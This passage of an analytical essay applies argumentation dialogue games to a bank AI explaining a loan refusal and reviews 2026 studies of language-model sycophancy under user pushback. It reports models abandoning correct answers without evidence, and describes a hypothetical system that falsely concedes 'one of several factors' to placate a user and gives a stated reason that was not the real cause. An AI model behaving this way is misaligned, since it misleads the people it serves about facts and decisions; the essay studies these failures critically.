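A customer who closes the window on their phone does not necessarily accept the explanation. They may be busy or upset, or may not know that they could reply. Silence might count as consent in a seminar, where everyone knows the rules and can speak up.

Still, one of Mackenzie's rules is worth keeping. A player may not defend a claim with a proposition that the other side is still challenging. Without such a rule, the system could say that Ana is a poor risk because of her short time in the job, and that a short time in the job matters because it makes her a poor risk.

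### Later protocols

In later games, a statement commits only the player who makes it. In Wells and Reed's persuasion protocol, from *Knowing when to bargain*, a player who defends a claim becomes committed to the claim, the reason and the link between them. The hearer may then accept, reject or challenge any of the three. Unlike a challenge, a rejection commits the hearer to the opposite of the statement, which the hearer may then have to defend.

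But Wells and Reed also let a player who faces a challenge withdraw from the dialogue without penalty. They intend this to save effort when the two sides are making no progress. A bank's system could use this rule to end the conversation the first time Ana asked a hard question, so only she should have the right to withdraw.

Removing the silence rule is not always enough to protect a hearer. Prakken reviews a 2003 protocol by Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud in which each player may claim only what it can support from its own beliefs. If the player is an AI system, nobody outside it can check that it has kept this honesty rule. Players also reason from each other's commitments. In one of Prakken's examples, a player claims p, and the hearer has a good objection to the only grounds for p but no direct argument for not-p. The hearer must concede p at once, before the grounds have come up. The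 protocol also lets a player answer "why p?" with p itself if p is one of the player's basic beliefs. The rule against repeating moves may then end the dialogue, and Ana's only answer would be the claim she had questioned.

In Prakken's 2005 framework, speakers commit only themselves and can put forward counterarguments, which fixes the two faults that matter most here. Every move after the first must attack or surrender to a specific earlier move by the other player. "Why?" and counterarguments are attacks, while concessions and retractions are surrenders.

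Prakken uses this structure to define who is winning at any point. A move is "in" if the other player has surrendered to it or if every attack on it is "out". A move is "out" if some attack on it is in. A move that nobody has attacked is therefore in. The player who made the opening claim is winning as long as that claim is in. Here is how Ana's dispute might go if she could bring up her savings.

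| Move | Replies to | Winning afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| System 1: refusing Ana was right | Nothing | System |
| Ana 2: why? | System 1 | Ana |
| System 3: she has been in her job for under 12 months, which normally makes refusal right | Ana 2 | System |
| Ana 4: her savings would cover the loan twice over, which normally makes refusal wrong | System 3 | Ana |
| System 5: time in the job outweighs savings, since the bank's lending policy ranks it first | Ana 4 | System |
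| Ana 6: why does the policy rank it first? | System 5 | Ana |

We can find the position after Ana's last move by working up from the bottom. Nobody has answered her question, so it is in, and System 5 is out. That puts her argument about savings back in, which puts System 3 out. Her first "why?" is then in, so the opening claim is out and she is winning. The dispute is now also about which of two sound reasons should count for more, a disagreement that PPD could not express.

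This way of scoring matters because an AI system can keep refusing to retract its claims. In PPD, such a system can never lose, but under Prakken's rules it is losing whenever it has left a good attack unanswered, whether or not it admits this.

The drawback is that the last unanswered move decides the matter. Prakken notes that players will rarely run out of attacks, since they can nearly always find another argument or challenge another premise. Ana can't keep this up as long as a language model, which needs very little compute to produce another move. Prakken's remedies include fixing a body of knowledge that neither side may dispute, and bringing in a third party who can tell a persistent challenger to argue against the claim instead of asking "why?" again. The bank could give that role to a human reviewer. In Gordon's Pleadings Game, which models the stage of a civil lawsuit before the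 trial, a player can challenge a challenge, and the disputed claim then goes to the court.

Prakken proves that the player who made the opening claim is winning exactly when the premises that remain defended justify that claim. The proof assumes that both players have made every relevant argument the stated premises allow, and that neither has surrendered anything. The premises can still be false, and a justified refusal may have had a different cause from the stated one.

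Tying every move to an earlier one also excludes some useful questions. Suppose a witness says the suspect was at home with them that day. A prosecutor who doubts the alibi might ask "Are you a student?", then "Was it the summer holiday?", and then "Don't all students go away for the summer?" The purpose of the first two questions becomes clear only with the third, and Prakken concedes that his framework can't accommodate those first two. Ana's questions about her colleague work the same way, so a system for her would need to keep PPD's free use of "question" alongside the newer rules.

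### Critical questions

If Ana can only ask "why?", she has to work out for herself where the bank's argument might be weak. Argumentation theorists have catalogued common patterns of argument, each with standard questions for testing it, called critical questions. The bank's argument from its repayment records fits a pattern that Walton calls argument from sign. In this pattern, a sign is present, the sign generally indicates a further fact in cases of this kind, and so the further fact probably holds. For Ana, the sign is a short time in a job and the further fact is that she is likely to miss repayments.

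Walton attaches two questions to this pattern:

- How strong is the correlation between the sign and what it is supposed to indicate?
- Could something else account for the sign better?

Suppose 4 in 100 borrowers with under 12 months in a job fall behind, compared with 3 in 100 other borrowers. The bank's statement that the first group misses more repayments would be true but a poor reason to turn anyone down. Ana could not learn how weak the reason is by asking only whether the statement is true. Asking how strongly it supports a refusal would get her the figures, which the bank has and ought to supply.

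The answer to the other question is more likely to come from Ana. Someone may have been in a job for only 8 months because they keep losing jobs or because a better employer hired them away. The bank's records may not show which is true of Ana, and it would be unreasonable to expect the system to prove it. She should say why she changed jobs, and the system can then ask for evidence. In PPD she could only ask "why?" here, but under Prakken's rules she can enter her explanation as an undercutting argument.

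Designers can build critical questions into the dialogue's moves. Prakken cites Atkinson and colleagues, who did this for arguments about what to do. They took their moves from the premises and critical questions of an argument from consequences. Prakken also reviews Bench-Capon's Toulmin Diagram Game, which splits "why?" into several requests and was meant to sound less stilted than the older games. After hearing a fact offered in support of a claim, a player can say "so?" to ask for the general rule that links the two, then "on account of?" to ask for whatever backs up the rule. When the argument is complete, a referee invites the opponent to make a case against it.

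On Ana's screen, "so?" would bring up the bank's rule about 12 months, and "on account of?" would bring up the repayment figures that support the rule. The system would then explicitly invite her to bring up her savings, so she wouldn't have to know that the dialogue rules allowed it.

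## When should the system take a claim back?

Ana's challenges are useful only if the system can back down when she is right, but it also has to stand firm when she is wrong. Krabbe calls this balance the problem of retraction. It is unreasonable never to retract a statement despite convincing arguments against it, but retracting at will makes argument pointless, because nobody can build on what has been said. In one of Krabbe's examples, a speaker agrees that a man is trustworthy but, when told that they must therefore accept his statement, replies that perhaps he is not really trustworthy. In one of Hamblin's games, both players could keep doing this forever.

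Every successful persuasion dialogue ends with one party retracting either the claim or their doubt about it. Krabbe therefore wants rules that allow the retractions a discussion needs and forbid or penalize those that would wreck it.

The rules for taking back a claim depend on the type of dialogue. They can be lenient in deliberation but should be strict in an inquiry, where later steps rest on earlier ones. Negotiation needs its own rules, and a system that softens a claim to please a user has in effect started to negotiate. In a persuasion dialogue, the rules also depend on the kind of commitment.

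| Kind of commitment | Can the speaker retract it? | Must the speaker say why? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion (the opening claim) | Yes | No | The speaker loses that dispute |
| Assertion (a reason for a claim) | Yes, in a permissive dialogue | No | Other reasons go with it |
| Free concession | Yes, in a permissive dialogue | No | Any argument of the speaker's own that uses it fails |
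| Presumption | Yes | Yes | The speaker has to justify the retraction |
| Principle or axiom | No | Does not arise | Giving it up ends the dialogue |

An axiom is a proposition that both sides have agreed to hold fixed throughout the dialogue. A principle is usually a hidden commitment that the other side has made explicit.

Under Krabbe's rule, a speaker who withdraws a premise also withdraws the premises linked to it in the same argument and any reasons offered in its support. The speaker keeps the conclusion and any separate argument for it. Krabbe corrected the rule to preserve separate arguments after a comment by Chris Reed. For example, Peter says that the fine skating weather is holding because John read so in the almanac. Olga asks what good the almanac is. Peter admits that it may not be much good and points to some weather reports instead. If Olga now asks whether John can be trusted,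 her question is irrelevant, because John's word mattered only in the argument that Peter has dropped.

Ana's questions about her colleague could set off such a chain. Suppose the system gives up its claim that 8 months in a job is too short for any borrower, and with it the step from her 8 months to the refusal (T → R in the earlier table). Then T, D and D → (T → R) leave its store as well. That leaves only R, the claim that refusing her was right, without support. The next time Ana asks why, the system must give a new argument for R or retract it too.

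### Giving in at the first question

Krabbe allows speakers to give in immediately and to give in without explanation, and both cause trouble when the speaker is an AI system. For example, Peter says the fine skating weather is holding, Olga asks why, and Peter answers, "Well, maybe not." Krabbe counts this as a successful dialogue because the disagreement is gone. A speaker who retracts an assertion is also yielding to the other side and, Krabbe suggests, does not have to argue for doing so.

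Both permissions are sensible for people. Peter probably had poor grounds, and he loses something by saying so. Krabbe thinks retraction should carry a small penalty, and relies on the knock-on retractions to provide it. But a language model that has given one correct answer, with no supporting argument, has no other claims to retract. It can drop the answer when the user asks "Are you sure?" without breaking any rule.

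*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which models changed 46% of their classifications when asked only "Are you sure?", averaged over ten models and seven tasks. Researchers call the tendency to side with the user sycophancy.

A flip involves more than Peter's "maybe not", because the model also makes a new claim and must give grounds for it if asked. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) separates models that switch to a wrong answer from models that stop defending the right one without committing to another. The second group retracts a claim without making a new one. The distinction can change results. One small model switched answers more often after simple doubt than after an emotional appeal. When the researchers also counted abandoned answers, the emotional appeal had the higher total, but that difference was not statistically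 clear.

### Yielding to pressure and updating on evidence

A system can be right to change its answer, because the user may have supplied a good reason. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured good and bad changes separately in two-turn conversations. In the first turn, a model answered a question with no comment from the user. The second turn varied by test.

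The test for unsupported yielding used questions that the model had answered correctly. The user suggested a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?" without offering evidence. In the paper's example, a model correctly says that Brendan Canty is a musician, then calls him a poet after an objection. The test for rational updating used questions that the model had answered wrongly and supplied a short reference note supporting the right answer. For example, a model that had credited a violin concerto to Tchaikovsky changed its answer to Max Bruch when given a note about Bruch's concerto. In another version, the user presented the same note as their own opinion.

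The questions covered common misconceptions, obscure facts, true-or-false claims, and math word problems. The four open models had 3 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards.

| Model | Right answers dropped under pressure | Wrong answers corrected after a note | Wrong answers corrected when the note was the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
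| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Both Llama models dropped right answers when challenged without evidence more readily than they corrected wrong ones when given evidence. The results varied widely by kind of question. On the true-or-false claims, where rejecting one answer leaves only the other, three of the models yielded more than 90% of the time. Qwen3 yielded on only 3.9% of the mathematical problems.

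In the last column, all four models corrected themselves less often when the same information was presented as the user's view. If a bank's system behaved similarly, it might give less weight to a fact about Ana's job because it came from her.

Ma and colleagues used pairs of better and worse replies to train models to hold firm, and found that this often made them worse at updating. Training Llama 3.1 to resist pressure on the true-or-false claims reduced yielding by 32.9 percentage points, but it also reduced updating by 53.7 points with a reference note and by 48.9 with the user's opinion. Teaching the same model to update on mathematical problems raised its corrections after a note by 15.0 points, but also raised its yielding by 11.7.

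Training for both aims at once still improved one measure while worsening another in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. Qwen3 had yielded least before training, but training it only to resist pressure made it yield more on all four question sets.

Yielding to pressure and updating on evidence also seem to share internal mechanisms. Ma and colleagues ranked the neurons, small computing units inside the model, by how much they contributed to each behaviour. On the questions about misconceptions, 32 to 45 of the top 50 neurons for yielding were also in the top 50 for updating, depending on the model. Each model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, so chance would produce almost no overlap. Pressure and evidence also shifted the models' internal states in similar directions. Part of that similarity may simply reflect the presence of a follow-up message, because both measurements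 compared a conversation that had one with a conversation that didn't.

The pressure in this experiment always came with a suggested answer, and a challenge without one may work differently. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, studied attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words. In the Llama model they examined most closely, 8 of the 10 most influential early heads stayed the same however the user phrased an opinion. When the user only expressed doubt, just 4 of the 10 were the same, and several of the others appeared to suppress the model's original correct answer. It may therefore be possible to train a model to keep its answer when a user merely asks "are you sure?" without making it ignore suggestions, though neither team tested this.

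### Do challenges repair wrong answers?

A system that yields to a bare challenge can lose more right answers than it corrects wrong ones. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separated what a user does (ask again, agree, object) from any answer the user supplies. Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, answered 119 of 200 trivia questions correctly. When the user said only "I think that's wrong", it lost 71 of the right answers and corrected 12 of the 81 wrong ones. When asked to answer again, it corrected none. It corrected 65 when the objection included the right answer, and lost 77 right answers when the user stated a wrong one without objecting. So the model mostly followed whatever answer the user supplied.

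*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found the same imbalance. Under pushback, two small models gave up right answers 41.8% and 43.1% of the time, but corrected only 12.5% and 14.0% of wrong ones. But the later study that separated switching from abandoning found that the imbalance shrank as models grew and vanished at 7 to 8 billion parameters, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Tran's results at 7 billion parameters show that it does not always vanish at that size.

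Larger models also change their answers when challenged, though less often when the user only expresses doubt. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, asked six commercial and open models, including o3, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whether hotel reviews were genuine. Replying "Are you sure? Please reconsider your answer" changed 4% to 11% of the verdicts. When the user asserted the opposite verdict, the models switched from right to wrong in 13% to 27.5% of trials (19.4% on average) and from wrong to right in an average of 6.1%. The exact percentages are doubtful, because they imply a bigger loss of accuracy than the 6.3 points Jittham reports. All six models are also well behind current ones.

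Newer models differ too much in how they respond to pushback for a single rate to describe them all. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, comparing each conversation with a copy that left out the user's pushback. On moral questions, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite view, but only 4.7 points more often after a mild challenge. Claude Haiku 4.5 was more sensitive to the challenge (21.7 points) than to the opposing view (13.1). Neither kind of pushback changed Claude Opus 5's verdicts.

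Their results on arithmetic problems show why it can be wrong to forbid retraction after a bare challenge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out its working in 15% of replies when nobody objected, and in 70% to 91% after most of the polite objections. Between 85% and 94% of those recalculations reached the right answer. The objections contained no new information, but they prompted the model to check its answer, and the check produced new information. Haiku 4.5 also changed many answers, but usually without written working. When the user stated the opposite answer, it gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones.

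Models that withstand simple pressure can still give way to stronger arguments. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026), newer flagship models often spotted and rejected a manipulative premise, but every model tested gave way to some line of argument. The researchers counted both switching sides and suspending judgement as failures, and did not measure how often either happened.

### Explaining a mistake fluently

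When a model backs down, it often adds an account of where it went wrong. A study published in October 2026 gives reason to be cautious about treating that account as a sign that the model has reconsidered.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) tested six models on three handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness. The writers were 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old's answer was the most formal, and the 45-year-old wrote about wanting season tickets for ice hockey. The models had to match the answers to the writers' ages and genders and state their confidence. In most versions of the task, Lee then revealed the correct matches and asked each model to explain its choices.

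| Model | Correct matches | Average stated confidence | Explanations that mention stereotyping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

Guessing would produce 33% correct matches. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations, and thanked the user at the start of 108 of them, but it was the least accurate model and the most confident. A model that is usually right has fewer mistakes to criticize, which might explain some of the contrast. It does not explain GPT-4o, which was about as inaccurate as DeepSeek but hardly ever mentioned stereotyping.

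Lee's study shows that a fluent diagnosis of an error is poor evidence of good judgement. It does not show that models fail to learn from their mistakes, because each session started afresh and no model could learn from its earlier explanations. The study was also small, with three texts on one topic, and its count of words beginning with "stereotyp" cannot show whom a model was blaming.

### Retracting only for a stated ground

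This evidence suggests amending Krabbe's rule for AI systems, so that a system may retract an assertion only if it names a ground for doing so. People already have this duty when they withdraw a presumption, and the amendment extends it to an AI system's assertions. In the notation used earlier, the new move could be "retract p since S", with the effect

C′ = (C − {p} − X) ∪ S

where X stands for the linked and supporting premises that go with p. The ground S enters the system's store as an assertion, so other people can challenge it.

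The ground for taking a claim back may be evidence from the user, an error that the system finds when it checks its work, as Sonnet 4.6 did, or a failed search for support. Without the last option, the system would have to keep defending claims it could not support. The ground must concern the claim itself. "You're right, I was careless" is not enough, because it does not identify what was wrong with the claim.

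Instructing the model to follow the rule may not be enough. Guo and Cui (2026), in *BeliefScope*, told three models to update on relevant new evidence and not on pressure. The instruction clearly made one model respond more to evidence under pressure, but the results for the other two were uncertain. Telling that first model only to resist pressure made some of its answers move away from what the user wanted. If a bank's system did this, Ana's objection would make it more confident in the refusal.

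Separate software could keep the record instead. *Agentic Interpretation* (2026) describes such a design for language models that analyse computer programs. When the software lowers an assessment or removes a claim, it records the old value and the reason, then resets any assessments the change affects. Another version limits how many times each claim can change, which prevents endless revision.

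The amended rule easily handles an empty challenge to Ana's loan refusal. If she only asks "Are you sure?", the system may recheck her application but may not reverse the refusal unless it finds a reason to. Ana might prefer a system that reversed refusals under pressure, but it would do the same for everyone else who pushed, while equally good applicants who accepted their refusals would get no loan. A loan officer could also talk such a system out of approving someone.

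In another variant, a clerk typed 8 months instead of 8 years. Ana sends her payslips, and the system withdraws its statement about her time in the job, citing the payslips as its reason. The argument that relied on this statement fails, so the repayment figures, though still true, no longer count against her. The system must then withdraw the refusal or find another reason for it, and the bank can see from the record which entry to correct.

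A model can state a ground for retracting a claim and still be wrong to retract it. *Who Flips?* (2026) takes models that have answered correctly and challenges them with a coherent argument for a wrong option, without any other pressure. A model that gives way can name that argument as its ground. Tran found that even a retrieved sentence that did not contain the answer could make a model abandon up to 70% of its correct answers. Ana is unlikely to check the grounds for a retraction in her favour, so the bank would need a reviewer to look at reversals as well as refusals.

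The ground the system gives may also not be what changed its answer. Guo and Cui point out that a model can cite evidence when something else helped change its answer. If Ana sent her payslips with an angry message, the system could cite the payslips whether or not the anger made the difference. A reviewer could at least check that the payslips justified the change.

The hardest test is the false claim that Ana's short time in the job caused the refusal. If she had to supply the ground for retracting it, the bank's mistake would go uncorrected, since she has no evidence until someone reruns the model. If the system can't cite a test on the model, it must withdraw the causal claim and give the lack of a test as its ground. The claim that the refusal was correct would stand, and the bank would still have to defend it.

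## What can be negotiated after a challenge, and what cannot?

Suppose the bank's system has withdrawn its causal claim but still maintains that the refusal was right, and neither side can persuade the other. Ana needs money and the bank wants to lend, so they may get further by bargaining. Even if Ana gets a loan this way, the bargain could not show whether the bank was right to refuse her.

For Walton, a commitment in negotiation is a sacrifice, not an assertion. Say Ana applied for 10,000 euros and the bank offers her 6,000, on condition that her brother guarantees the loan. She can ask whether this is a good deal or whether the bank will keep its word, but it makes no sense to ask whether the offer is true. If she turns it down, the bank no longer has to lend her anything. But the bank's assertion that borrowers in new jobs miss more repayments stays in its commitment store until the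 bank retracts it.

The word "concession" blurs this difference because it can mean either something a bargainer gives up or a premise that someone grants. If Ana settles for 6,000 euros, she gives something up, but she doesn't grant that 10,000 would have been too much.

### Offers, rejections and reasons

*A Protocol for Arguing about Rejections in Negotiation* (van Veenen and Prakken, 2006) sets out moves for two parties who bargain over several terms at once, such as the brand and price of a car.

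| Move | What the speaker does | Possible replies |
|---|---|---|
| request | Asks for an offer, leaving some terms open | offer; withdraw |
| offer | Proposes a complete set of terms | a different offer; accept; reject; withdraw |
| reject | Turns the offer down | a different offer; why-reject; withdraw |
| why-reject | Asks for the reason for the rejection | claim that the terms are unacceptable; withdraw |
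| accept | Agrees to the terms | None (the negotiation ends) |
| withdraw | Leaves without a deal | None (the negotiation ends) |

The reply to "why-reject" is a claim, so it opens a persuasion dialogue inside the negotiation. In the worked example, Olga offers Paul a Peugeot and he rejects it. When she asks why, he says that French cars are unsafe and cites a car magazine. Olga objects that the magazine is German and that German magazines are usually biased against French cars. Paul answers that this magazine has a very high reputation, but he can't support this claim, so he retracts his objection to French cars. Olga may now offer him another French car.

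Olga could not have offered Paul a discount to drop his worry about safety. Under the protocol, neither party may make a bargaining move while a persuasion move is still open to them. If Paul had successfully defended his objection, Olga's later offers would have had to respect it, which would have ruled out every French car. Van Veenen and Prakken prove that arguing about rejections never raises the maximum number of bargaining moves needed to reach a given deal, and sometimes lowers it. That number excludes the moves spent arguing, so the whole conversation may still be longer.

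Ana could use "reject" in the same way. She turns down the 6,000 euros, the system asks why, and she says she doesn't need a guarantor because her savings would cover the loan twice. If she defends this successfully, the system can no longer make offers that require a guarantor.

Under the protocol, an offer may add terms to the original request but may not change any that the request has fixed. If Ana asks for exactly 10,000 euros, the bank can't offer her 6,000. To be offered less, she would have to leave the amount open. Wells and Reed's negotiation protocol is more flexible. An offer has the form "If you accept X, I will concede Y", and a counter-offer may change X, Y or both.

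Parties can also give reasons for an offer. In *A framework for argumentation-based negotiation* (Sierra, Jennings and colleagues, 1997), software agents back their proposals with arguments. *Argument-based multi-issue negotiation* points out that agents that exchange only offers may refuse ones they could have accepted if they had known the reasons. Suppose the bank proposed 6,000 euros to keep Ana's monthly payments down. If it tells her so, she can suggest borrowing the full amount over a longer period, which might suit them both better.

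### What Ana can bargain over

| What is at issue | Open to bargaining? | What a deal would involve, or what settles the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Further documents | Yes | Ana sends a year of bank statements and a loan officer looks at her application again |
| The size of the loan | Yes | The bank lends 6,000 euros instead of 10,000 |
| A later review | Yes | The bank promises to reconsider in four months |
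| Extra detail in the explanation | Yes, beyond what the law requires | The bank runs more tests on the model and Ana agrees to wait for the results |
| How long Ana has been in her job | No | Her payslips |
| Whether her 8 months are a good reason to refuse her (the support claim) | No | Repayment figures and her circumstances |
| Whether her 8 months produced the refusal (the causal claim) | No | Tests on the model |

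Ana gives up time and privacy when she sends her bank statements, and she may reasonably want a second look at her application in return. But once the bank has the statements, they are evidence. If they show that she can afford the loan, the bank can't ignore this on the ground that it promised only a second look.

The output claim, that the refusal was correct, is also a matter for argument, but it does not fully determine what the bank does next. The bank could still believe that lending Ana 10,000 euros was too risky and lend her 6,000 instead, because a smaller loan exposes it to a smaller loss.

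Ana also needs to know why the bank refused her before she can judge an offer. A promise to reconsider in four months would do little for her if the bank refused her because of her postcode. She might also accept a smaller loan to make up for a weakness in her application that played no part in the decision. So the bank should test its causal claim, or withdraw it, before it makes her an offer.

Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, make a similar division for AI agents in general. Uncertainty about a fact calls for inquiry, competing proposals call for deliberation, and conflicting interests may call for negotiation. They criticize systems that put every disagreement through a fixed number of debate rounds, because such systems have no principled way to determine when a conversation has achieved its purpose.

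### Meeting an objection halfway

Someone who makes an offer in place of an argument in a persuasion dialogue commits what Walton and Krabbe call the fallacy of bargaining. In their example, which Wells and Reed retell, critics catch a finance minister profiting from certain tax exemptions. The minister argues that the exemptions should be allowed for the time being, then offers not to oppose a bill that benefits his critics if they don't press for penalties. He had a duty to defend his position on the exemptions, and the offer doesn't do that.

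A language model can make the same mistake without openly offering anything. Suppose Ana says she doubts that her time in the job was the reason for the refusal, and the system replies that she has a fair point and that this was only one of several factors. The system has run no test and has no evidence of several factors. It has given up part of its claim to get Ana to drop the rest of her objection, although the reply sounds like a reasonable correction. The new statement is also false, because her postcode produced the refusal.

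Ana can recognize an offer of 6,000 euros and refuse it, but she cannot tell that "one of several factors" is also an offer, because it is phrased as an assertion. She will probably take it as something the system has found out. The system has moved from persuasion to negotiation without her agreement, and the claim she challenged still has no grounds.

Models often concede when a user objects without giving a reason, so this kind of shift is a realistic danger. Mirsky and colleagues warn that sycophancy can reinforce agreement at the expense of useful correction. A partial concession may be harder to notice than a complete one because it looks balanced.

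Sometimes the evidence supports a position between the two sides. If the repayment figures show that borrowers in new jobs fall behind only slightly more often than others, the system should say that Ana's 8 months in her job are a weak reason for caution. It must hold that position however Ana feels about the refusal, because the position is based on the figures. The rule that a system must name a ground for any retraction distinguishes this case from a concession made to placate the user, since the user's displeasure is not a ground.

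### When a shift to bargaining is legitimate

The finance minister's offer would have been less objectionable if he had defended his position first and everyone had agreed to bargain. Wells and Reed consider the shift legitimate if the parties make it openly, all of them agree to it, and nobody uses it to escape a burden of proof. In their example, Harry and Sally are arguing about the washing up. Sally says she always does it, and Harry says he has just hoovered the living room. Neither convinces the other, so Harry offers to wash up if Sally takes the rubbish out. This offer can get the dishes done, even though taking the rubbish out has no bearing on whose turn it was to wash up.

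Wells and Reed's protocol allows an offer as soon as the other side has flatly rejected the opening request, even if nobody has argued for it yet. They acknowledge that this leaves room for the fallacy and suggest a stricter rule, under which the party that made the request must have defended it at least once. The stricter rule would suit a bank, whose system would have to give Ana grounds for the refusal before offering her a smaller loan.

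Requiring one defence is still a weak condition, since the system could give a single poor argument and then start to bargain. Van Veenen and Prakken's ban on bargaining while any argument remains open is too strict in practice, because a party can usually raise another argument. A workable rule for Ana's dispute would fall between the two. Before bargaining, the system would have to answer her outstanding challenges, retract the claims it can't support, or get her explicit agreement to leave a point unsettled.

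Whether a dispute can be negotiated also depends on its subject. In *Reply to David Godden's Commentary on "Splitting a Difference of Opinion"*, Van Laar and Krabbe (2016) defend compromise for people who have to make a practical decision and can't convince one another on the merits. They agree with Godden that their account does not automatically apply to disputes with no practical side. But scholarly disputes sometimes require a practical decision too. For example, scholars writing a dictionary together may disagree about how to define a term and still settle on a wording so that they can finish on time.

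The hard cases are practical decisions that depend on a disputed fact. Van Laar and Krabbe imagine two parties who share a climate goal. One thinks a set of measures will be enough to reach it, and the other thinks costly additional measures are needed. They could compromise by adopting some of the additional measures, even though they disagree only about a fact. Godden objects that any rational third party would reject such a compromise. Van Laar and Krabbe reply that in most controversies there is no judge whom both sides accept as rational and neutral, so the parties have to manage without one.

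This reply works for part of Ana's dispute with the bank. Nobody can know in advance whether she will repay 10,000 euros, and lending her 6,000 is a sensible response to that uncertainty. But rerunning the model with a different postcode can show whether the postcode changed the decision. Where such a test is available, the bank can't claim that there was no neutral way to settle the matter.

The two sides must also remember that they compromised. Van Laar and Krabbe call mistaking a compromise for a resolution of the disagreement the "fallacy of middle ground". They imagine two prisoners who each believe they deserve a reward of 5 and that the other deserves nothing. The prisoners negotiate and settle on 3 each. A prisoner commits the fallacy if he comes to think he deserved only 3, but not if he takes the 3 and still thinks he deserved 5.

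A bank's software could easily introduce this fallacy into its record of Ana's commitments. In Wells and Reed's protocol, a party that accepts an offer adds the disputed item to its commitment store, just as it would if an argument had persuaded it. Only a separate entry for the offer shows that the parties made a deal. In their example the disputed item is a task, so this does little harm. But if the bank made "the refusal was right" part of its offer, Ana's acceptance would put that proposition in her store, and the system could use it against her the next time she complained. The bank should therefore record her acceptance of 6,000 euros separately from anything she has conceded in argument.

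Van Laar and Krabbe also agree with Godden that plea bargaining is very risky, because prosecutors know more than defendants and can push them into unjust deals. A bank has a similar advantage over Ana, because it has the repayment records and the model, and she may need the money this month. The option to bargain could also make the bank's arguments worse, since a bank that expects to haggle has a reason to open with a harsher refusal than it can justify. In the Netherlands, prosecutors can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer that a defendant may accept without confessing guilt. The bank's offers should at least work the same way, so that Ana can take the smaller loan and still dispute the refusal.

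### What European law settles in advance

If Ana lives in the European Union, she has some rights without having to bargain for them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Article 22 allows a company to make such decisions when a contract requires them or the person has consented, but the company must then let the person express a view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*, a commentary on an earlier ruling about credit scores, sets out these safeguards along with the GDPR's other rules on automated decisions.

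The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on the meaning of this phrase in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract for 10 euros a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. It may be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

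The words "actually applied" are directly relevant to the causal claim. The bank's explanation to Ana is clear, polite and true about her employment, but it doesn't describe how the model used her data. Telling her how different data would have changed the result would immediately reveal the postcode's role. The duty therefore requires more than a plausible reason, though the bank can meet it only if it has tested the model.

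The bank might object that its model is a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a company making this objection must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. National law may not impose a blanket ban on access whenever a trade secret is involved. So the bank cannot decide the matter alone, and should not offer Ana some information about its methods in return for dropping her complaint.

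Article 22 may not apply if a loan officer makes the final decision. Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* covers some of these cases, according to the guide *EU AI Act Article 86*. It applies to decisions based on the output of most kinds of high-risk system listed in the Act, including systems that assess people's creditworthiness. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation using the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

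It is debatable whether Ana can already rely on Article 86 in December 2026. The Act generally applied from 2 August 2026. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus kept that date and postponed only certain duties and kinds of system. When the European Commission proposed the delay, Euronews (2025) reported that AI used to assess loan applications would not face the full rules until December 2027. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* says the delay applies to Chapter III of the Act, with 2 December 2027 as the latest date for systems like the bank's. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the legislators later replaced the Commission's flexible timetable with fixed dates.

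Article 86 is in Chapter IX, not the postponed Chapter III, which suggests that it has applied since August 2026. But Chapter III contains the rules that classify a system as high-risk. A bank could argue that until those rules apply, no system counts as high-risk, so Article 86 does not cover any system. The GDPR rights do not depend on whether that argument succeeds.

The rights differ in how much conversation they require.

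| Right | What the bank must do | Could a one-shot rationale satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the logic involved (GDPR) | Describe how it actually used Ana's data | Yes, if it is accurate and she can understand it |
| Explanation of the decision (AI Act, Article 86) | Explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Yes, if it is clear and meaningful |
| Expressing a point of view (GDPR, Article 22) | Let Ana put her case | No, because she must have a turn |
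| Human intervention (GDPR, Article 22) | Have a person step in | No |
| Contesting the decision (GDPR, Article 22) | Consider her objection | No |

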